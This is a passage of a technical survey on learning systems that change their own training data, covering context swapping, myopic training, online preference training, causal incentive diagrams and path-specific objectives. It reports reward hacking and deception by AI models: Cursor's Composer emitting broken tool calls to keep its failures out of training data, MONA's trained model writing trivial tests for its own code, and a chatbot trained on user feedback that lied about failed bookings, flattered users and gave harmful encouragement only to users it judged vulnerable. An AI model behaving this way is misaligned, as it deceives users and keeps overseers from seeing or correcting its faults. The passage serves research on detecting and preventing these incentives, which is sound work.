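Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to remove the incentive. It trains $N$ learners on $N$ copies of the environment and moves every learner to a new copy at each step, with learner $i$ in copy $(i + t) \bmod N$ at time $t$, so the benefit of cooperating goes to the learner that enters the copy next. With 100 learners and selection every ten steps, a learner spends one step in each of ten different copies before the outer loop scores it, and it returns to a copy only after 100 steps.

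If a fraction $q$ of the population cooperates, a newly arrived learner receives the benefit of cooperation with probability $q$. Cooperators expect a payoff of $q - 1$ and defectors expect $q - \frac{1}{2}$. Defectors do better by $\frac{1}{2}$ for any value of $q$, so selection again favours the myopic behaviour.

In both unit tests, swapping brought failures down to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in small populations with very short intervals. With ten learners and selection after every step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also eliminated Q-learning's failures, even though those runs had no outer loop.

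In the simulated news site, swapping did not significantly affect how far or how fast the audience changed under population-based training. Without population-based training, it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuited to this environment because the copies of the site start out alike but develop different audiences, and what works for one may not work for another. A real website would have the same difficulty. Its readers would also talk to readers of other editions, but the method assumes that copies don't affect one another.

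### What the other methods hold fixed

Each method for handling a deployed policy's effects on its data assumes that something stays constant, but a learner that trains on data from people can change what the method assumes is constant.

| Method | What it holds fixed | What breaks when the learner changes its data |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | The right action in each state | Labels from earlier rounds may recommend actions that are no longer right |
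| Importance weighting | The outcome of each action in a given situation | Logged rewards describe how people responded to earlier policies |
| Causal adjustment | The causes of the outcome and their strength | An effect estimated last year may not hold for the people the learner has since influenced |
| Pessimism | The environment that produced the log | A well-recorded action can still get a reward below its supposed lower bound |
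| Offline-to-online training | Transitions and rewards in both stages | Old records go out of date, and new ones do so as the policy moves |
| Performative methods | The data that each model eventually brings about | The response may depend on earlier models too, and the score includes gains from changing people |

Except for the performative methods, these approaches produce wrong estimates once people change, though fresh data can correct them for a while. The learner's incentive to change its own data is a separate problem, and better estimates can make it worse. On the news page where readers acquire a taste for alarm, a learner that estimated their response correctly would learn that encouraging the taste increases its reward.

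In each round, a search for a performatively stable model hides the incentive to change the data, because, as *SPRINT* (2025) explains, the optimisation compares models on fixed data from the deployed model. A search for the optimal model deliberately reveals that incentive, as when *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) estimates how the data shift with the deployed model and includes that estimate in each update. Someone worried about a recommender's influence on its users might therefore prefer a stable model to a better-scoring one, as long as nobody then chooses among several stable models by their scores.

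When the world also changes for other reasons, it is hard to tell which of these things a learner is doing. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) extend the theory to data that respond to the deployed model and also drift for outside reasons. They redefine stability and optimality as targets that move over time, and work out when repeated retraining can keep up. A learner's success at keeping up doesn't show whether the learner or something else changed the data. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes that once a recommender trains repeatedly on its own users, its improvement has three possible explanations: it learned what the users like, the users changed, or it taught them to behave in ways that score well.

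### Learners that count the future

A reinforcement learning researcher could object that none of this is new. If an action changes people, the change belongs in the state, and an algorithm that maximises long-run reward will take it into account. On this view, the learners in the unit tests failed only because their designers intended them to ignore future reward and then counted it as a failure when they earned more reward over time.

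The objection is right about the rewards. In the game against one's past self, cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1, so cooperation is the correct choice whenever the discount factor is above ½. An engineer who sets the discount factor to 0.99 can expect a learner to give up some immediate reward to improve its own future situation.

However, a learner that takes the effects of its actions into account also exploits them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves this using control incentives. A learner has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner choosing an action has a control incentive over every later state and reward. In one of the paper's experiments, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to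 pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but very simple tests that almost any code would pass.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) shows the corresponding effect for media recommendations. A standard Q-learning algorithm learned a policy that changed simulated users' content preferences and benefited from the change. The algorithm needed no outer loop or special starting conditions to do this, though the simulation was much smaller than a real recommendation system and used hand-chosen rules for how opinions shift.

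The reward alone doesn't determine whether a learner's influence on its own data is a fault. A collision-warning system, for example, is meant to change its own data by preventing crashes. If it is rewarded for the number of crashes avoided, it should influence drivers as much as it can. If it is rewarded for the share of predicted crashes that happen, it would do better by warning drivers too late to brake. The algorithm works as intended in both cases, but whether its influence is welcome depends on the designers' purpose, which they may not have written down.

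Designers also cannot simply forbid all influence on users. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) criticises definitions that treat any significant change in preference as manipulation. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers define a set of "safe shifts", which could be the ways users' preferences would change without interference from the system. Before deploying a new recommender, designers would train a model of users on past interactions, use it to predict how the recommender would change their preferences, and penalise changes outside the safe set.

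This supplies the missing specification, but someone has to choose the baseline and estimate it. Records from a site that has always used a recommender contain no data on users without one, which is the coverage problem again. A designer could also exclude particular causal paths from the objective, so that it rewards a recommender for predicting tastes but not for changing them.

MONA, a myopic method from Farquhar and colleagues, trains a learner only on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The learner has a control incentive over its current state, reward and approval, but not over anything that comes afterwards. The approval must be a forecast, because when the researchers let it depend on how actions had turned out, the problem could return even though the optimisation was still myopic. For the same reason, the proof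 would not cover an outer loop that chose among MONA-trained models by their results in use.

A learner trained myopically won't discover good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. Myopic training also does nothing to prevent harmful actions that earn immediate reward, such as telling users what they want to hear.

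### Testing a trained model

The unit tests examine a training algorithm, and later researchers have asked whether a finished language model would pass them. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that a language model's initial training on recorded text is "consequence-blind". The model's outputs can't change the text it will train on, so training can't reward it for changing that text. The argument fails once the training text includes output from AI systems.

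*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, an online post by one of the 2020 paper's authors, proposes checking this directly. It reports no results, and much of it explains why they would be hard to interpret. A language model has no built-in reward, so the experimenter has to specify the goal. If this is done in the prompt, the outcome may depend on the wording. Fine-tuning the model on the game with a discount factor of 0 is cleaner, and the author would regard persistent cooperation after that as fairly strong evidence of a dangerous model.

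Even then, a model might cooperate because its training text is full of people who plan ahead. It might also recognise the test, since the 2020 paper is probably in its training data. A comment below the post suggests making the game unlike anything in the training data, perhaps by using an invented language, so that imitation can't explain the result.

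## Language models trained on fresh samples and live users

A language model first trains on recorded text, which its outputs can't change. Later training often uses text the model has just written, so its behaviour determines which answers it learns from. In a few products, the reward also comes from the people who read those answers, and they may respond differently as the model changes.

### From fixed preferences to fresh samples

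Much of this later training uses preference data, in which a person or another model has compared two answers to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model to predict these comparisons, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, skips the reward model.

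Both usually assume that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$, where $r$ is a hidden reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. RLHF maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it was before this stage. The best policy for that objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

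Taking logarithms shows that $r$ equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The constant cancels when two answers are compared, so DPO can fit the policy directly to the preferred answer $y^+$ and the rejected one $y^-$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

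Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write either of two answers, and raters prefer the first 73% of the time. The reward gap is then 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the trained policy should write the first answer $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as often as the second.

The DPO loss can be computed for answers from any source, so engineers first used it offline. In online DPO, the current model writes several answers, a reward model or an automatic checker ranks them, and the same loss updates the model before the next round. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places online DPO between offline preference training and ordinary reinforcement learning, and notes that it can learn only from answers the model produces.

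### Slightly stale samples

GRPO, a baseline in the earlier comparison of coding agents, uses rewards instead of pairs. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage $A$ is its reward minus the group's average. If one of five answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 0.8 and the others get −0.2 each. If all five are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

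Generating answers is expensive, so engineers may make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the answers come from a slightly older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. PPO, the algorithm on which GRPO is based, corrects for this with an importance weight on each token (a word or part of a word), and training maximises

$$\min\left\{\rho_t A,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A\right\}, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

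Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the probability of a token in a good answer has risen from 0.10 to 0.13. Its weight of 1.3 is above the limit of 1.2, so raising the probability further no longer improves the objective. Clipping also stops training from lowering the probability of a token in a bad answer once that probability has fallen by more than 20%.

Weighting each token separately avoids multiplying hundreds of ratios over a whole answer. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that the proof behind PPO's weights needs a separate advantage for each token, whereas GRPO gives every token in an answer the same one, so they ran GRPO only on fresh samples.

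### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, another baseline from the coding-agent comparison, the student writes the answer and a stronger teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token at every point. A common objective is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t \text{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)\right],$$

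where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. As with DAgger, the student gets feedback in situations that its own mistakes have produced. The feedback is also more detailed than a single reward. If a proof goes wrong at its fortieth token, the teacher's probabilities can reveal the error there, while a reward of 0 applies equally to all the tokens before and after it. But the student is learning to match the teacher, so the method also passes on the teacher's mistakes.

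Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, use a related method that distils a reward model. They train on the reward gap between two answers rather than on a rater's choice between them, which removes the noise in those choices. Under the model above, a rater picks the worse answer 27% of the time when the reward gap is 1. They prove that their method learns faster than DPO if the rewards are exact. In their experiments, performance improved steadily over successive rounds, while some existing methods got worse.

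### How much fresh samples help

Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often the model that writes the answers gets the latest weights from the model in training. This ranged from never in offline DPO to after every update in online DPO. All runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An automatic checker scored the mathematics answers, and a reward model scored the chat answers.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval |
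|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new weights every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | – |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% |
| DPO, new weights every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% |

The first two columns are accuracy on mathematics problems, and the third is the rate at which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers to a baseline's, adjusted for length. Training on newer samples clearly beat offline DPO, but the samples didn't have to come from the latest model. In mathematics, waiting 100 updates didn't measurably reduce accuracy. Training with the same interval was too unstable for chat, where the training set was so small that 32 updates used every prompt once.

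The chat gains are less certain than the mathematics gains because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, and the trained models' answers got longer. Lanchantin and colleagues chose among saved versions using a score that corrected for length. Training on chat alone reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, so using fresh samples didn't preserve skills that the reward didn't measure.

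On mathematics, online training also made the model's choice of next token much less varied. Adding a term to the loss to preserve variety didn't reliably solve this. As the model's answers become more alike, the next round of training has fewer alternatives to compare.

### Coverage and the value of a reward model

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of offline DPO's disadvantage to data coverage. It proves that offline DPO needs data that covers every answer any candidate policy might produce. RLHF needs coverage only for policies close to the reference policy, because it samples from the current policy and can measure how far that policy has moved from the reference.

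Suppose there are three possible answers, and the comparisons include only the first two. The reference policy writes the third answer 0.1% of the time and splits the rest equally between the other two. Two trained policies both write the first answer 7.4 times as often as the second, but one still writes the third answer 0.1% of the time, while the other writes it 99% of the time. The DPO loss is the same for both because it depends only on the ratio between the first two answers. The divergence penalty in RLHF, however, is about 0.3 for the first policy and 6.8 for the second.

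Song and colleagues therefore add fresh, unlabelled answers to DPO, using them only to measure this penalty. They report better results than DPO on summarisation and chat.

Kim and colleagues study how a policy's coverage of the target policy changes during training. After one sufficiently large batch of comparisons, the policy moves closer to the target, so its next answers are more informative. In a simplified setting, the number of comparisons needed to get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target grows like $C \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ online, where $C$ measures how poorly the first policy covers the target. For any learner limited to the first policy's samples, the number can grow like $C/\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two factors multiplying $C$ are 4.6 and 10,000. The theory assumes that every new comparison follows the same fixed preferences, but live users' preferences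 may change.

Many online systems get no new human preferences, only a reward model's scores. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, tested this case on a summarisation task. They trained a reward model on the same comparisons as offline DPO, had the policy write 25 summaries for each prompt, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a new pair. The online version did better than offline DPO with the same loss, settings and number of updates. A further round also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO.

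This is puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than its training data. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the offline and online methods find the same policy. They accept that coverage contributes to the difference in practice, but argue that it can't fully explain it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples make the optimisation easier.

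They are most convinced by the explanation that recognising a good summary is often easier than writing one. A reward model learns a fairly simple test of quality, and reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that do well on such a test. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, also credits a separate preference model for much of the online advantage, and transfers what that model learned into an offline method.

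The advantage can disappear if the scorer is unreliable. In *CroCo* (2026), which trains models across languages, online DPO did worse than offline DPO when the reward model was separate from the policy. The paper attributes this to repeated training on the reward model's scores, which amplified its biases. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which uses a weaker model to label data for a stronger one, warns that this approach may do poorly online unless engineers keep updating the scorer. As the policy changes, it can produce new kinds of answer that a frozen reward model was not trained to judge.

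### Code suggestions trained on live users

Live users provide new judgements as well as new situations. Tab, a model in the AI code editor Cursor, predicts a developer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and describes how the company trains it on whether developers accept its suggestions.

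In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a developer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Tab should therefore make a suggestion only when the suggestion has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the possibility of making more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

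Cursor uses the policy gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(s),\, a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(s,a)\right],$$

where $s$ is the state of the developer's code, $a$ is the model's action and $\theta$ stands for its weights. The formula requires actions from the current policy, so Cursor deploys each new version to users before making the next update. Deploying a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

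The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so most of the benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions. These are the company's own figures, and the post gives no sample size or margin of error.

#### What the gradient omits

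The formula treats the distribution of states, $P(s)$, as fixed. The analysis that follows is an inference from the formula, not something Cursor reported. Accepted suggestions become part of the code in which Tab makes its next ones, and developers who see many poor suggestions may stop reading them. If the state includes everything about the developer that affects acceptance, the distribution depends on the model and the full gradient has a second term:

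$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(s)\, R(s,a)\right].$$

As a made-up example, suppose Tab shows a suggestion in a share $x$ of doubtful moments, and developers accept these suggestions with probability $0.40 - 0.2x$ because they pay less attention as suggestions become more common. The average reward per doubtful moment is then $x(0.15 - 0.2x)$.

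An update that treats the acceptance rate as fixed keeps increasing $x$ until developers accept only 25% of suggestions. This happens at $x = 0.75$, where the average reward is zero. The average reward is highest at half that share, $x = 0.375$, where it is 0.028. As on the news page, fresh data doesn't fix this, however often Cursor deploys a new version.

The omitted term would also reward Tab for making developers easier to please. Leaving it out removes that incentive from each update, but choosing among versions by their long-term results could bring it back.

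### Failed attempts that disappeared from the data

By 2026, Cursor was using a similar method to train Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model, runs tests to catch serious regressions and deploys the new version.

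The company argues that training on real sessions removes an important source of error, because a developer is harder to simulate than a developer's computer. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. These are again a vendor's own results, without sample sizes or error margins.

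The post also describes two cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a better score without doing what its designers wanted. In the first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data.

Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer would succeed at a hard task 20% of the time. An honest attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call is discarded, which has the same effect as a reward of 0. Training therefore makes honest attempts less likely and broken calls more likely.

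The remaining data would also make the model look better than it is. If Composer succeeded on 90% of 800 easy tasks and 20% of 200 hard ones, its overall success rate would be 76%. If it then broke its calls on every hard task, only the easy tasks would stay in the data, which would show a 90% success rate, while users would see only 72% of all their tasks succeed. The model would have changed its training data even though no user's preferences or habits had changed. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

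In the second case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. Asking a question is sometimes the right response, but the reward never discouraged further questions, so the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose these faults better than a simulator, and that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". This is plausible when users' complaints reach the people or the reward that can correct the model. But in the first case, the discarded examples never reached the reward, no matter how annoyed users were. In the second, engineers had to notice the falling edit rate themselves. The company's argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, which it fails to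 do in reward hacking.

### Approval as a reward

Users' approval is harder to interpret as a reward than whether an edit stays in the code. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart emoji, as about 0.1% did. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which was optimised for hearts, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of heart reactions.

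They then trained two new versions with different weights on predicted hearts and tested each on live users, with at least a million prompts per version. The lower weight raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and the higher weight raised it by 28%. But training too hard on predicted hearts could lead the model to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often gave hearts when ending a conversation warmly and the model learned to imitate those endings. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell too. The reward model's accuracy on earlier chatbots did not guarantee that it would remain a good training target once the new chatbot learned to exploit it.

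OpenAI had a more visible failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT too agreeable. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. The company believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also said the model's memory of past conversations sometimes worsened the effect.

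Before release, offline evaluations generally looked good and users in a small A/B test liked the model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to release the model based on the positive results. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began reversing it three days later.

An A/B test that measures approval can't independently check a model trained to win approval. The episode is good evidence that the reward and tests missed an important fault. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs reactions alone caused the fault, because OpenAI had combined several changes in one update and called its explanation an early assessment.

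### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already tested this kind of training on simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). In each round, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters talked to users played by other language models, which gave positive or negative feedback. The researchers trained the Llama model on this feedback before the next round.

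When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the trained model encouraged users to give in to drug use or violence. In another setting, users did not see that a booking tool had failed, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds even though the original model had safety training.

In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from cues in their background, giving them harmful encouragement and behaving normally with everyone else. This earned reward from both groups, whereas encouraging everyone would have lost reward from the other 98%.

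Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Filtering out bad conversations worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the filtered model stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from booking, which was harder to spot. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after training, and none when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

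#### When the model can't tell users apart

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, examined whether targeting still occurs when users don't reveal what they want. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on simulated users and varied the share who privately wanted validation from 0 to 50%. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged half the posters to be at fault.

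The untrained model told about 34% of the at-fault posters that they had done nothing wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this rate almost unchanged, and each ten-percentage-point increase in their share added three to four points. After training, the model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who weren't as accurately as before, but it was more likely to endorse both. Endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they explicitly asked for honesty and by 13 when they didn't.

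When the user's goal was stated during training, the model targeted validation-seekers, as in the earlier study. It endorsed at least 96% of them whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter than before with other at-fault posters. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the simulated users' emotional reactions with another model's rating of the whole conversation. The effect shrank but remained, which suggests the problem is not specific to one kind of reward.

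Both studies use simulated users, so they don't measure how many real people reward bad advice. They do show that the effect of training depends on what the model can infer about its users. A model that can recognise users who reward flattery may flatter only them, while one that can't may become more flattering to everyone.

### Whether the users changed

In all of these cases, the reward favoured something its designers didn't want. None shows that a model changed real people's preferences and that training then reinforced the change. Heart reactions and thumbs-up can reward flattery even if users' tastes haven't changed. The simulated users' rules for giving feedback also stayed fixed across training rounds.

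In one setting studied by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot advises a simulated user who is considering something harmful, such as trying cigarettes. If the user goes ahead, the simulation gives them a good experience, which raises their later ratings in the same conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks and make the harmful choice more likely. It gained reward by influencing what the user did, but the researchers had written that benefit into the simulation and acknowledge that it is unrealistic.

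There is some evidence that chatbots can affect real users. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites a study in which three weeks of repeated interaction with sycophantic AI changed how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. The paper cautions that the studies it cites don't establish a complete feedback loop from sycophancy to manipulation and loss of privacy. To apply the result to training, researchers would need to know whether the affected users gave the chatbot higher rewards and whether the next update increased the behaviour that affected them.

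To test whether a model changes its users, a company could assign users at random to two versions for several weeks, then give both groups the same version. If the groups still reacted differently, the earlier versions would have changed how they respond. An ordinary A/B test doesn't show this because the two groups are reacting to different models. To find out whether training exploits changes in users, the company could compare a model trained on the same users in every round with one trained on new users each round.

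## Causal methods for limiting a learner's influence on people

Experiments like these reveal a system's influence on its users only after deployment. Before training, designers can check whether the objective would reward the system for changing people and, if so, alter the objective.

### Diagrams of what a learner gains by controlling

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes this check with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, utility nodes represent the quantities it is trained to maximize, and chance nodes represent everything else. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses.

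Their diagram of a recommender has five nodes:

- the user's original opinions (chance)
- the system's model of those opinions (chance)
- the posts it shows (decision)
- the user's opinions after seeing the posts (chance)
- the user's clicks (utility)

The original opinions affect both the model and the later opinions. The recommender has access to the model when it picks the posts. The posts affect the later opinions, and the clicks depend on both the posts and the later opinions.

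Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to a utility node. The path posts → later opinions → clicks meets this condition, so the recommender may gain by changing opinions. For example, if emotional users click more predictably, it may show posts that stir up strong emotions. Users' original opinions also affect clicks, but no arrow leads from the posts to those opinions, so the recommender can't gain by trying to control them.

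The formal definition separates two effects of a decision. Let $X_d$ be the value that the variable $X$ would take under decision $d$, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility if $X$ responded to $d$ while everything else responded to the decision the agent really makes. A control incentive exists if, for every optimal policy and some $d$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{X_d}\right] \neq \mathbb{E}\left[U\right].$$

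If the diagram has no path through $X$, the two sides are equal whatever the numbers are. If it has one, they differ for some possible numbers, though perhaps not for the actual system's. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but it can't show how strong one is, because posts that barely affect opinions produce the same diagram as posts that transform them.

A designer who leaves a real arrow out of the causal diagram will also wrongly clear a design. Everitt and colleagues point out that many arrows follow from the designers' own choices, such as what the reward depends on. But the arrow from posts to opinions is a claim about people, and a log with hidden confounders may not be enough to show whether it is true.

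One proposal is to reward the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, which would remove its incentive to change users' opinions. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Posts may still change opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward. The recommender still earns reward by choosing posts the user would like.

This works only if the predictor hasn't learned from clicks that earlier posts influenced. Everitt and colleagues propose training the predictor to estimate how many clicks each post would get if the user saw only that post. Suppose the news page instead retrained its predictor every night on that day's clicks. Monday's stories would change readers' tastes, Monday's clicks would change the predictor, and the predictor would set Tuesday's reward. A diagram of a single day would not show this path. A learner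 that maximised reward over several days, or an outer loop that selected learners by their later rewards, could exploit that path.

### Path-specific objectives

Freezing a model of the user is one case of a more general method. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide the environment into a "delicate" part and the rest. A delicate variable is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's political beliefs may be. The learner's reward for an action $a$ is computed as if the delicate variable $Z$ had followed the course it would have taken under a default action $\bar a$:

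$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\right] \quad \text{instead of} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[U(a, Z_a)\right].$$

The learner gets full credit for the effects of its action that bypass $Z$ and none for the effects that pass through it.

They illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the short route, beside a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the water and takes the short route. If the learner's calculation assumes the person stays on the path, pushing gains nothing, and the learner takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the learner takes the short route, so it still responds to the person's position but has no incentive to change it.

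Designers have to decide what "would have happened" means. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines:

- simulate the delicate variable under a policy that the designers trust
- write a rule for how the variable changes by itself
- hold the variable at its present value

Any of these removes the incentive, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the action the learner is considering. They can still lead to different policies.

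#### Two weeks on the news page

In the version of the news page whose readers acquire a taste for alarm, the click rate is 0.20 for calm stories and $0.15 + 0.2a$ for alarming ones, where $a$ is the share of alarming stories readers are used to. Suppose the page must run one kind of story for two weeks. Readers start at $a = 0.1$, and by the second week they are used to what they saw in the first. If the page runs alarming stories, the click rate is 0.17 in the first week and 0.35 in the second, when $a = 1$.

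| Readers' taste in the calculation | Average click rate, only calm | Average click rate, only alarming |
|---|---|---|
| As it would really develop | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Held at $a = 0.1$ | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| As it would develop if the page picked stories at random | 0.20 | 0.21 |

An ordinary learner that counts both weeks runs alarming stories. These score 0.03 lower than calm ones at the readers' present taste, but the change they cause in that taste adds 0.09. A path-specific learner holds taste fixed, so it leaves out the 0.09 and runs calm stories.

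With the random baseline, however, the learner runs alarming stories. A page that picked stories at random would show alarming ones half the time and so give readers some taste for them, which makes alarming stories look slightly better than calm ones. The learner still gets no credit for its own effect on readers' taste. Here the choice of baseline determines what readers see, so the owner has to justify that choice.

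#### Changes that nobody rewarded

In another edition, readers start at $a = 0.3$ and click on 21% of alarming stories. Even with their taste held fixed, alarming stories score higher, 0.21 to 0.20, so the path-specific learner runs only those. By the second week, readers click on 35% of them. The learner was not rewarded for changing readers' taste, but its choices changed it anyway. If the owner then plans the next two weeks with taste fixed at its new value, alarming stories score higher by 0.35 to 0.20.

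Farquhar and colleagues call a variable stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to harm it, and their method is safe only for stable variables. A variable can be stable but still easy to manipulate. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people are already pushed in many directions, but the readers of this page are not stable. Proving in advance that a variable is stable remains an open problem.

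The same thing happened in their main experiment, which used the simulated news site from the work on hidden incentives. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a site may earn loyalty through good service. They applied the correction to the score that population-based training used to select recommenders, so it acted on the outer loop. All three baselines slowed the drift in interests without meaningful loss of accuracy or much effect on loyalty, and added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping, by comparison, slowed the drift at first but ended with more of it.

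Interests still drifted when the recommender chose at random, because the simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see. Removing the recommender's incentive to change interests therefore can't stop this drift.

#### What the calculation needs

The designers need to observe the delicate variable at least in part, which is difficult for beliefs and tastes. Except for effects that take a single step, they also need a simulator or further assumptions about what causes what, because experiments alone are not enough to calculate the path-specific score. For example, if alarming stories change both how often readers visit and what they like, the score depends on readers who visit as often as people shown alarming stories but have the tastes of people who weren't, and no trial has a group of such readers.

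### Predicting and penalising changes in preference

A path-specific objective ignores changes in taste, whereas the 2022 proposal by Carroll and colleagues penalises those outside the "safe" set. Their model of users learns from records of the lists a recommender showed and the items people chose:

1. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates their current preferences.
2. A choice model turns those preferences and the next list into a probability for each item.
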